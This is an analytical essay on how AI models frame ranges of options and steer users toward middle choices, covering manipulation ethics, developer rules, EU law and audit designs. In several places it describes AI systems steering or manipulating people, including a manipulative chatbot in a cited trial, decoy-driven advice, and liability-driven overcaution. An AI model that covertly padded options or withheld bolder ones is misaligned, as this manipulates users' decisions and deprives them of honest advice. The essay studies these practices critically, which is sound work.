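An assistant nearly always has to show some range. There are endless possible plans between 0% and 80% in shares, so it has to select. It could recommend one plan or ask questions first, but that would influence the client too. The fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't by itself justify steering the client on purpose. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), argue that a choice swayed by accidental features of a menu is morally different from one that someone has deliberately shaped by exploiting flaws in how people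 decide. Deliberate shaping gives someone else partial control over a person's deliberation, even if every option remains available. They still think some influence of this kind is justified.

Every range affects choices, so no range is neutral in that sense, but some ranges mislead people more than others. As with the savings adviser, a client who places herself by rank is misled only if the offered range differs from the range that suits people in her position. "Neutral" therefore has a workable meaning for portfolios, though not for requests without a numerical scale.

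The evidence that people err toward risk is mixed. Sharpe and colleagues found that people drank more when a shop dropped the smallest cup or added a larger one, and a small firm could easily underestimate what might go wrong if it replaced a database in one weekend. But savers can err toward caution. Mitchell and Utkus describe automatically enrolled workers, many of whom kept the conservative investment their employer had chosen, which may have been too cautious for the younger ones. An assistant therefore needs to know which way people err in a particular setting, and ideally which way this person is erring. If it knows which way this person is erring, it can tell them so instead of arranging the range.

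An assistant can make the cautious plan the middle one by leaving out bolder plans, for example by showing plans with 20%, 40% and 60% to someone who might reasonably want 80%. The client can then get the missing plan only if she suspects it exists and asks for it. The assistant can instead add an even more cautious plan that nobody should take. This keeps every option available, so it fits libertarian paternalism better, but it suggests to the client that some sensible people would choose the added plan.

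### Four things an assistant might be doing

Trimming and padding are easy to confuse with ordinary good advice. The firm with the ageing database shows the difference. An assistant could influence its choice in any of these ways:

| Act | Example |
|---|---|
| Showing a representative range | Offers patching the old system, moving one department at a time, and switching overnight with a fallback, because each would suit some firms in this position |
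| Recommending openly | Offers the same three and recommends moving one department at a time, because the firm has no technical staff |
| Leaving out a dangerous option | Doesn't offer to replace everything in one weekend with no fallback |
| Adding an extreme that nobody should take | Offers a return to paper records, so that patching the old system looks moderate |

When the range is representative, people still lean somewhat toward the middle, since they may avoid the ends for reasons unrelated to what they learn from the range. But what the firm infers from the range is roughly true, because each plan is included for the reason the firm would assume.

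An open recommendation influences people much more than the range does, at least in the experiments with chatbots that argue for one option. The recommendation is also easier to defend because the firm can see both the advice and the reason for it. If the reason is wrong, perhaps because the firm has just hired an engineer, the firm can say so and the assistant can change its advice. The firm can't correct a range this way because a range doesn't come with a reason.

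Leaving out a dangerous option restricts choice more than libertarian paternalism allows, but the restriction can be reasonable. Listing the weekend replacement might make switching overnight look moderate, and a hurried reader might pick it. Leaving out the dangerous option without saying so is harder to justify, because the assistant may not know the firm's circumstances. A firm that is about to close and needs its records for only another week might sensibly take the risk. The assistant can say in one sentence that it left out a switch without a fallback because a failure could destroy the firm's records.

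Adding the return to paper records is the only one of the four that depends on the firm misunderstanding why an option is there. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Adding the paper plan fits this definition because it exploits the firm's aversion to extremes and the assistant hides why the plan is there. It fits whether or not revealing the reason would weaken the pull toward the middle.

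A defender could reply that the compromise effect doesn't always require a false belief. If people avoid extremes because they weigh drawbacks more heavily than advantages, the paper plan changes the comparison without misinforming anyone. This defense covers only part of the effect, since Prelec and colleagues attributed most of it to inference. Hausman and Welch's objection applies even to that part, because the firm would have changed its mind without a reason.

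A better defence is that somebody else may already have skewed the range. Suppose a fund company has just shown the client plans with 60%, 80% and 100% in shares, and the assistant adds plans with 20% and 40%. The new plans make the 60% plan look less cautious, as the assistant intends, but they are also real plans that suit many people. The assistant has corrected the company's range by making it more representative, without needing a plan that nobody should take.

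An assistant can arrive at the same three plans in different ways, so an auditor can't always classify an answer by looking at it. One test is to try to describe, for each option, a user who should choose it and who fits what the actual user has told the assistant. For example, a firm about to close should choose the weekend replacement, but it is hard to think of anyone who should go back to paper.

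### Who gains and who loses

The protective range may not even protect clients. Suppose 100 clients choose between the 40% and 60% plans. The 40% plan suits 60 of them and the 60% plan suits the other 40, but 60 choose the 60% plan, so as a group they take too much risk. The assistant then adds the account paying no interest. Nobody takes it, but 12 of the 60 people who would have chosen the 60% plan switch to the 40% plan.

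| | The 40% plan suits them | The 60% plan suits them |
|---|---|---|
| Choose 40% before the addition | 30 | 10 |
| Choose 60% before the addition | 30 | 30 |
| Choose 40% after the addition | 36 | 16 |
| Choose 60% after the addition | 24 | 24 |

After the addition, the proportion of clients with the 40% plan has risen from 40% to 52%, and clients as a whole hold less in shares. But the number who have the plan that suits them is still 60 (30 in each group before, 36 and 24 after), because the assistant has moved six people to the right plan and six to the wrong one.

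Let *W* be the number of people who wrongly choose the bold plan, *R* the number who rightly choose it, and *f* the fraction of both groups that switches. If correcting an error is worth *G* to a person and causing one costs *L*, the total effect is

$$f\,(WG - RL)$$

In the example *W* and *R* are both 30, so the result depends on whether *G* is larger than *L*. The protective range does more good than harm if taking too much risk is twice as harmful as taking too little, but the gains and losses cancel if the two errors are equally bad. A stronger effect doesn't help, because *f* multiplies gains and losses alike.

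The calculation assumes that the pull toward the middle is equally strong for everyone. A defender of arranging the range could say that the people who switch are mostly those who were unsure, while clients with good reasons for taking more risk keep their choice. That is plausible, since strong preferences and close calls shift for different reasons, but people can also be sure of a bad choice. Many of those who were nearly indifferent also have little to gain from switching.

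In Sabour and colleagues' trial of chatbots giving advice, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to move to a harmful option in the financial problems. The trial didn't vary the range of options, but it suggests that people who doubt their own judgement may be easier to sway, whether or not the change is good for them.

Now suppose the assistant asks when the client will need the money and then openly recommends a plan. Suppose also that the recommendation is right for three-quarters of clients, and that one in five of those who would have chosen differently follow it. Of the 40 clients who had the wrong plan, 30 get the right recommendation and six follow it. Of the 60 who had the right plan, 15 get the wrong recommendation and three follow it. That leaves 63 clients with the right plan instead of 60. The gain is small, but it comes from using what the assistant knows about each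 client, which is impossible when the assistant pads the range in the same way for everyone.

Good intentions are weak evidence that advice helps, and the same applies when an assistant arranges a range of options to protect people. In Sabour and colleagues' trial, people who talked to the neutral agent about financial problems moved to the best option in 32% of cases and to a harmful one about as often. With emotional problems, they moved to the best option in 28% of cases, about twice as often as to a harmful one.

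### Safer for whom?

A plan can be safer for the company that runs the assistant than for the person who takes it. If a bold plan fails, the user may blame the assistant, but few people complain about an investment that grew too slowly. A company that wants to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity therefore has a reason to prefer cautious plans even for people they don't suit.

Steering people toward safer plans can cost long-term savers a lot of money, though it might help those who need their savings soon. Suppose shares return 7% a year and the rest of a client's savings 2%. A plan with 60% in shares then grows by 5% a year and one with 40% by 4%. After 20 years, $100,000 becomes about $265,000 in the first plan and $219,000 in the second, a difference of about $46,000. Actual returns vary from year to year, so the plan with more shares isn't certain to do better. For someone who retires next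 year, the safer plan might be a good choice, because she would lose a third less if shares fell before then.

Doing nothing can also be the riskier plan. Patching the old database looks like the cautious end of the range because the firm changes least. But suppose the old system has a 10% chance of failing beyond repair in any year. Over five years, the chance of failure is

$$1 - 0.9^5 = 41\%$$

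If moving to a new system carried a one-off 15% risk of equally bad damage, patching would be the riskiest plan. An assistant that ranked the plans by how much they change would then put the target at the wrong end. The usual answer is to rank them by expected harm instead, but that requires an estimate of the harm, which the assistant could give the firm directly.

User satisfaction won't reveal these mistakes. In the financial problems, 87% of people who talked to Sabour and colleagues' manipulative agent found it helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral one. In the emotional problems, the figures were 86% and 87%. Only 13% of those who used the manipulative agent for financial problems mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. A company would therefore learn little from asking clients whether they liked a protective range, and would have to find out later whether the plan suited them.

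### The same technique in a seller's hands

An assistant that can make a cautious plan look moderate can do the same for an expensive one. Defenders of protective ranges can fairly reply that sellers already use range framing, and that a well-meaning assistant doesn't help its users by refusing to. But many people turn to an assistant to get away from sellers' menus. If they learn that assistants arrange ranges for users' own good, they have less reason to trust even a range that wasn't arranged to influence them.

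The distinction also becomes harder to maintain once the assistant handles the purchase. OpenAI's Filipino release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release*, describe ChatGPT Wallet, which lets the assistant go from finding a product to paying for it. Before it pays, the user reviews the merchant, items and total, and authorises the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. This protects people from purchases they didn't approve, but they can't tell from it whether the assistant made the product look moderate by placing it next to an overpriced one.

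### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave. Neither has a rule about the range of options, but several of their rules are relevant to it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and it counts concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints as steering. A range arranged to protect users might not break this rule, because it serves their interests and not the assistant's. It could still conflict with OpenAI's aim that the assistant support people's thinking "without attempting to influence or constrain their conclusions", although that sentence is about forming opinions and applies to savings plans only by analogy.

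OpenAI's honesty rule applies more directly. By default, the assistant should not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, and it should be open about anything it does that a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential. The firm would surely be surprised to learn that the assistant had listed paper records only to make another plan look better. Silently leaving out the weekend replacement could also break the rule, if knowing about it would change how the firm saw the other plans.

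The honesty rule is only a default, though, and a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can override it with explicit instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the assistant to conceal which model it runs on, and the assistant complies. OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may violate its usage policies, and it says it will not allow their use for manipulation. A fund company that ordered a padded range would risk losing its account, but the model might still obey.

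These rules come from the October 2025 edition. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The listed changes concern teenagers, false or unsupported premises, outdated guidance for older models, and the assistant's capabilities and limits. OpenAI doesn't mention the rule on steering among them, but both updates also included smaller edits that it doesn't describe.

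Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* puts more weight on judgement than on rules. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company released it on 21 January 2026 and uses it directly in training. Anthropic wants Claude to consider a user's long-term wellbeing, which could support arranging the range to favour safer plans, but it does not want Claude to be paternalistic or dishonest. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user asks it to fix a bug in a way it disagrees with, it may voice its concerns but should then try to do what the user wants. For savings plans, this favours recommending one openly and then helping with whichever the client picks.

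Anthropic also warns against "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability" and treats excessive caution as just as real a risk as harm. An assistant that always left out the bolder options would not meet this standard. The constitution's honesty rules cover false impressions created by selective framing, and Anthropic tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses. This fairly clearly rules out the paper plan. A representative range is compatible with all of these principles, even though its middle option will gain some share.

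*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a draft from the research organisation Forethought, proposes that an assistant should help people see options they have missed, including intermediate ones, and recommend one when it has enough context. Under the proposal, the assistant should also openly raise concerns the user didn't ask about, for example by saying that it will "flag" them "separately". The author spent only a couple of days on the draft and calls the conclusions very tentative.

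One of Forethought's examples shows how hard it is to offer more options without also steering. The head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after worrying test results. In the suggested reply, the assistant points out that there are choices besides pausing and continuing, and proposes, among other things, a 90-day pause with criteria for resuming. This is useful advice, but it also puts a new option between two extremes, so some people may choose the 90-day pause just because it is in the middle. The assistant can't avoid this without hiding a good idea, but it can explain why the option is worth considering, as it does in Forethought's reply.

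In another example, an executive is dividing computing power between teams. The assistant recommends a meaningful increase for the AI safety team and admits that it is partly considering the benefit to society, not only the company's near-term priorities. When the executive rejects the advice and asks for help justifying a minimal allocation for that team, the assistant states its disagreement and then helps. If it had instead padded the range of allocations to steer the executive, it would have hidden that motive.

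### EU law on manipulation

European Union law is concerned more with harm and distorted decisions than with paternalism. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company can break this rule without intending harm, because the ban covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those that aim to.

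The condition of significant harm probably excludes most protective ranges. Moving a client from 60% to 40% in shares might cost her nothing, and the company could argue that it reduced her risk. A seller's padding of the range to move a retiree into an unsuitable investment would be more likely to meet the condition. The long-term saver who ends up $46,000 poorer falls somewhere between, and it isn't clear how a court would treat a loss that appears only after 20 years.

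The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, has no such condition. Article 25 forbids online platforms to design their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. But it covers services that publish users' content, such as marketplaces and social networks, so a private conversation with an assistant may well fall outside it. It also leaves out practices that EU consumer and data protection law already cover. The article's examples, which include giving one choice more prominence than others and asking repeatedly for a decision the user has already made, concern how an interface presents choices, not which choices it includes.

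A narrower law may matter more for savings plans. A 2023 directive on financial contracts concluded at a distance, which EU countries have had to apply since 19 June 2026, bars firms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers when selling financial services online. Firms that use chatbots or robo-advice to explain a contract must also let the consumer ask for a human. These rules therefore apply more clearly to a bank's assistant than to a general-purpose one that sells no financial products.

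Proving that a range changed a decision would be difficult under any of these laws. Nobody can tell from one conversation whether a client would have chosen the 60% plan if the assistant had not added the account paying no interest. A regulator could randomly assign users to see different ranges and find that 12 more in every 100 chose the safer plan, but the experiment wouldn't identify which 12. The AI Act refers to groups as well as individuals, which may make this kind of evidence easier to use.

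## Which interface designs reduce steering toward the middle?

A company that runs an assistant can change how it presents options and measure whether the change works, without waiting for a court to decide whether a range manipulated anyone. Nobody seems to have tested the designs below on ranges that an AI model wrote, so most of the evidence comes from shopping experiments and studies of other biases.

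Some common design advice would add to the steering. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends offering diverse options, but also listing the likeliest one first and, where it makes sense, selecting it in advance. A savings assistant that followed this advice would list one plan first and make it the default, adding to any advantage the plan had from being in the middle. The guidelines also recommend highlighting the differences between similar options. A comparison table does this by grouping information by attribute, and Cataldo and Cohen found a stronger compromise effect with that layout.

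### Starting with the user

An assistant can ask what someone needs before showing her any options. A client who knows she'll need her money in three years has less reason to treat the range of options as evidence of what suits her. The best support for this is indirect. It comes from research on *choice overload*, in which too many options make people less willing to choose or less happy with their choice. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) pooled experiments on this, including three by Chernev. People with an ideal product in mind did better with the larger of two sets, by about 0.3 standard deviations, while people without one did worse with it, by 0.5 to 0.7. These experiments varied the number of options and not the ends of the range, so they show only that people who bring their own standard depend less on the set.

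An assistant's questions can also steer people. In Banchio and colleagues' model, an assistant led people to the wrong item using only honest questions that sorted the items into groups. Questions about the person's circumstances are safer, such as "How many hours could you manage without the database?" This question is also open-ended, so it has no middle answer, unlike a robo-adviser's five-point scale.

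The assistant can go further and ask the user to write down a plan, with reasons, before it comments. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with ordinary recommendations. Its 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, were asked to build a portfolio from 31 funds for a fictional, fairly cautious 40-year-old. One assistant recommended trades when the user pressed a button. The other added comments to the user's written rationale and mostly avoided naming funds to buy.

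With the recommending assistant, 45% of the trades people made were ones it had suggested. With the commenting assistant, 23% of trades departed from the plan people had written, and people may have made some of those changes on their own. People also looked at more funds when they had to write a rationale (about 20, against 13). But the task took them 17 minutes instead of nine, and fewer said that the assistant had given them new insights (52% against 67%). The study was too small and exploratory for significance tests, and neither assistant offered a cautious, a moderate and a bold portfolio. If the approach protects people from range framing, the rationale probably has to be specific enough for a client to compare the three plans with it, such as "about 40% in shares, because I retire in ten years" rather than "something sensible".

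A third approach is to let the user set the ends of the range. The assistant asks for the least and the most she would put in shares, then offers options between them. If she says 10% and 50%, she may still be drawn to the middle, but of her own range. However, a user has to know much of what she came to ask before she can name both ends.

Any number the assistant mentions while asking could also pull the user's answer toward it. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team asked some people whether more or fewer than 100 babies are born in the United States each day, and asked others the same question with 50,000. Everyone read that the number was random and then gave their best estimate. The median estimate was about 24,000 higher among people who saw the larger number, although the true figure is about 9,900. An assistant that asks "Would you go as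 high as 80%?" might have a similar influence, so it should ask for the ends of the range without suggesting any numbers.

### Showing more of the range

A bar that marks where the options fall in the full range would give a client the information she needs to correct for a skewed set. If the full range runs from 0% to 80% in shares and the assistant offers 40%, 60% and 80%, the bar shows the 60% plan three-quarters of the way up. The bar counters only contextual inference, in which clients judge what is typical from the options they see. Simonson printed the market-wide range beside his calculators and the compromise effect still occurred, so a bar would probably weaken the effect without removing it. Whoever composes the set also decides where the bar ends. If it runs from 0% to 100%, a client of average taste will aim for 50% instead of 40%.

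A slider has no middle option, but it still has a midpoint and usually a starting point. According to *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, a starting number affects which judgements feel extreme. For example, 1,000 pounds sounds like a reasonable weight for a giraffe, but it feels extreme to someone who has just been thinking about 15 pounds. By the same logic, a slider that starts at 20% will probably produce lower answers than one that starts at 60%. A designer can avoid this by showing no handle until the client clicks on the line. Sliders work only for quantities, so they can't be used for a choice such as whether to patch a database or replace it.

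Offering a longer list of options seems to weaken the compromise effect. Stanley and Wedell (2024), in *Impact of choice set complexity on decoy effects*, had people choose groceries and found that both the compromise and attraction effects shrank when the number of options rose from three to nine. In the nine studies in *Seemingly More Extreme*, people also chose objectively more extreme options from larger sets, which tend to contain several options near each end.

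A longer list can therefore also be used to steer. Suppose a composer offers plans with 20%, 40% and 60% in shares but wants clients to take about 70%. Adding only a 70% plan would make it the most extreme option. If the composer adds plans with 70%, 75% and 80%, the 70% plan looks more ordinary because two others hold more shares. The midpoint of the list is then between 60% and 70%, although the midpoint of the offered range is 50%. Spacing the plans evenly across the full range would prevent this, and *Seemingly More Extreme* reports that the make-up of a large set can weaken the shift toward extremes.

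Changing the number of options may not have one predictable effect. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Consumers Go to Extremes* describes three studies by John Gourville and Dilip Soman, who argue that offering more options can lead people to prefer extremes rather than avoid them. This depends on whether the options vary along the same continuous attributes, such as price.

### Would a longer list overwhelm people?

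The usual objection to longer lists is choice overload. In the best-known experiment, 30% of shoppers who saw a display of six jams bought one, but only 3% of those who saw 24 did. Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 63 conditions from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants, and found a mean overload effect of 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12). Scheibehenne's repeat of the jam experiment, in a German supermarket, found no overload.

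Results varied widely around the average, with strong effects in both directions. On average, the experiments compared about seven options with 34, so a list of nine savings plans would be closer to the small sets than to the large ones. Five of the experiments compared three options with ten to 30, and four of these leaned toward the larger set and one toward the smaller. These five didn't test three options against seven or nine, but they give no reason to think that seven would be too many.

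A better reason for caution is that, in Stanley and Wedell's research, people took in a smaller proportion of the information and made worse choices as the number of options rose. They were also more likely to decide by their most important attribute and use the others only to break ties. A client who picks the plan with the highest expected return has avoided the pull toward the middle, but she may not have looked at the fees. An assistant offering nine plans could reduce this problem by describing each in one line and adding detail only for the ones she asks about.

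### Separating the options

Having people judge each plan separately should weaken any pull toward the middle that comes from comparing plans. This worked for the AI model that Rajput and colleagues tested, but it also made the model less accurate. People would probably become less accurate too, because it is hard to judge a 1% fee without seeing another fee. They could also end up judging later plans against the first one.

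Changing the layout is a milder version of the same idea. According to *Attentional Dynamics and Context Effects* (2023), simple changes to where options appear on a screen can cancel or reverse context effects. The paper's computer model produces the compromise effect just by assuming that people spend more time comparing similar options. An assistant could therefore describe each plan in its own paragraph instead of in a table with a row for fees and a row for risk. But Cataldo and Cohen's reversal is a warning, because a layout that makes the middle plan lose share for no good reason also distorts choice. The aim should be to keep choices the same when the range shifts, not to minimize the number of people who take the middle.

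Shuffling the order of options deals with only part of the problem. *What drives preference for the compromise option?* (Kim, Spence and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments, one of them in the field, that separated the effect of having middling attributes from the effect of being in the middle of the display. Both gave an option an advantage. Position mattered more when people were short of time, and attributes mattered more when they weren't. Shuffling should therefore help hurried users most, though an unordered list of savings plans is harder to read.

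### A way out and an explanation

A "none of these" choice lets users reject the whole range, but recent replications by Evangelidis cast doubt on whether opting out weakens the compromise effect. Users must also imagine what is missing, which people rarely do unprompted. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, 2.7% of the control group chose something outside the two options they had come with, compared with 20.0% of those for whom the system generated a third option. Two buttons reading "more cautious than these" and "bolder than these" would probably help more, because they show users that such options exist.

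The assistant can also state how it picked the options, but this may not reduce steering. Research on this question has studied *nudges*, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any option. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 results from 23 publications and found that disclosing a nudge did not weaken it. If anything, people followed the nudge more closely. However, 88% of those results concern defaults, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) describes an exception, a study by Gråd and colleagues in which greater transparency reduced the share of participants affected by a nudge from 62% to 50%.

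The pull toward the middle therefore probably won't vanish when an assistant says "I put the moderate plan in the middle because people tend to choose the middle". Saying which options were left out may help more. The client who only suspected that her adviser had left out the cautious plans could correct half of her 20-point error. If the assistant says "I left out plans with less than 40% in shares", she can correct all of it. Nobody appears to have tested such a statement, and it helps only if it is true. A model generates its explanation the same way it generates the options, so it can claim to have covered the full range when it hasn't.

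### Asking a chatbot for a second opinion

Someone who distrusts a range can show it to another chatbot. BIT's experiment, which included the question about births, tested whether help from a chatbot reduces biases. In August 2025, 3,793 British and American adults worked through scenarios designed to trigger known biases. One group had no help, and a second could choose to consult a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A third had to send the chatbot a message before answering. A fourth had to do the same with a version that asked questions instead of giving answers.

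| Bias | How BIT measured it | No chatbot | Had to consult the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Extra people keeping a worse meeting room after paying in full | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Extra people switching to a worse route after bad luck | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | Change in the median estimate of births | 24,000 | 2,000 |
| Attraction (decoy) effect | Fall in people choosing the cheap subscription when a decoy is present | 10 points | 30 points |

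The chatbot reduced three biases but increased the decoy effect, the one closest to the compromise effect. People chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print-and-online one for $125, and half of them also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription for $125. Without a chatbot, the decoy didn't make the print-and-online subscription more popular, so the 10-point fall presumably came from people choosing the decoy.

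When the decoy was listed, the chatbot could identify it and warn that it pushes people toward the more expensive subscription, but it then recommended that subscription as "the most logical choice, based on a direct comparison". When the decoy was absent, the chatbot sometimes dismissed the more expensive subscription as a pricing trick, which steered people toward the cheap one. A model that can identify a decoy may still give advice that depends on it. The version that asked questions didn't significantly reduce any of the four biases.

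BIT didn't test the compromise effect, and uneven dropout makes its figures less certain. Only 70% of those who had to consult the chatbot finished the survey, compared with 94% of those without one. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, allowing for this difference could greatly shrink or even reverse some of the results. When people later faced new decoy and sunk-cost scenarios without help, those who had used the chatbot did no better than the others.

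### How to audit an assistant's ranges

None of these designs is guaranteed to work, so a company or regulator has to measure what an assistant offers and how people respond. This is easiest to do for savings plans.

1. **Write the requests.** Describe perhaps 20 people who want a savings plan, varying age, income and when they need the money.
2. **Fix a reference range for each person.** Independent advisers name the least and the most in shares that could suit her, before anyone sees the assistant's answers.
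3. **Repeat each request many times.** Use a new conversation each time, and test the product that customers use, because hidden formatting can matter.
4. **Place the options on an outside scale.** For savings this is the percentage in shares. For other requests, judges rate each option separately, in shuffled order and without labels such as "balanced".
5. **Compare the centre of each offered range with the centre of the reference range.**
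6. **Test on users whether moving the range moves their choices.**

*Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026) is a useful model for the third step. It reports 1,296 single decisions by AI borrowers in 12 fixed situations, with the order of the options varied. Under the original interface, listing "borrow more" first instead of last raised the share of requests to borrow more by 29.2 percentage points. An analysis of an earlier test traced the largest part of the effect to the order of the options in an example of the answer format, which a human customer would never see. The paper calculates its margins of error using the 12 situations, not the 1,296 decisions, as the independent units. An auditor should do the same, because a thousand answers about one retiree are little evidence of how the assistant treats a 30-year-old.

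For the fifth step, let the reference range run from *a* to *b* and the range in answer *i* from *a′ᵢ* to *b′ᵢ*. The tilt of that answer is

$$d_i = \frac{a'_i + b'_i}{2} - \frac{a+b}{2}$$

The tilt is also the error made by an average client who picks the option whose place in the range matches her rank among clients. The auditor should report both the average tilt and the average size of the tilt, ignoring its sign. Suppose the reference range is 0% to 80%, and half the answers offer 0%, 20% and 40% while the other half offer 40%, 60% and 80%. The tilts are −20 and +20 points, which average to zero, but with every answer this client's choice is off by 20 points.

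Besides the centre of the range, the auditor should record its width and the position of the middle plan. A set of 35%, 40% and 45% has no tilt, but its lowest option is 35 points too high for the most cautious client. A set of 0%, 70% and 80% has no tilt either, but its middle plan has far too much in shares for most people. People may also see an option other than the middle one as the compromise. The students in Chernev's *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* usually called an option with equal ratings on each attribute the compromise, even when it was at the end of the range. If an assistant rates its options out of ten, a separate group of people should say which one looks like the compromise.

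The sixth step needs real people rather than simulated users. One group sees plans with 20%, 40% and 60% in stocks, and another sees 40%, 60% and 80%. The auditor keeps the descriptions of the 40% and 60% plans identical and randomizes the order on the page. The auditor then measures, in each group, what fraction of the people who choose either of those two plans choose the 60% plan. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% requires about 170 such people in each group.

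Testing a countermeasure, such as a bar showing the full range, takes many more people. The auditor would need four groups, so that each of two sets of options is shown with and without the bar. The auditor would then compare how far the choice shifts with the bar and without it. Detecting a fall in the shift from 15 points to 5 takes about 750 people per group, or 3,000 in all, again counting only those who choose one of the two plans. The task should take every group about the same time, to avoid the uneven drop-out in BIT's experiment.

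The auditor has to repeat the work whenever the company changes the model or the screen. In the simulated lending market, revising the interface cut the effect of order from 29.2 points to 15.3.
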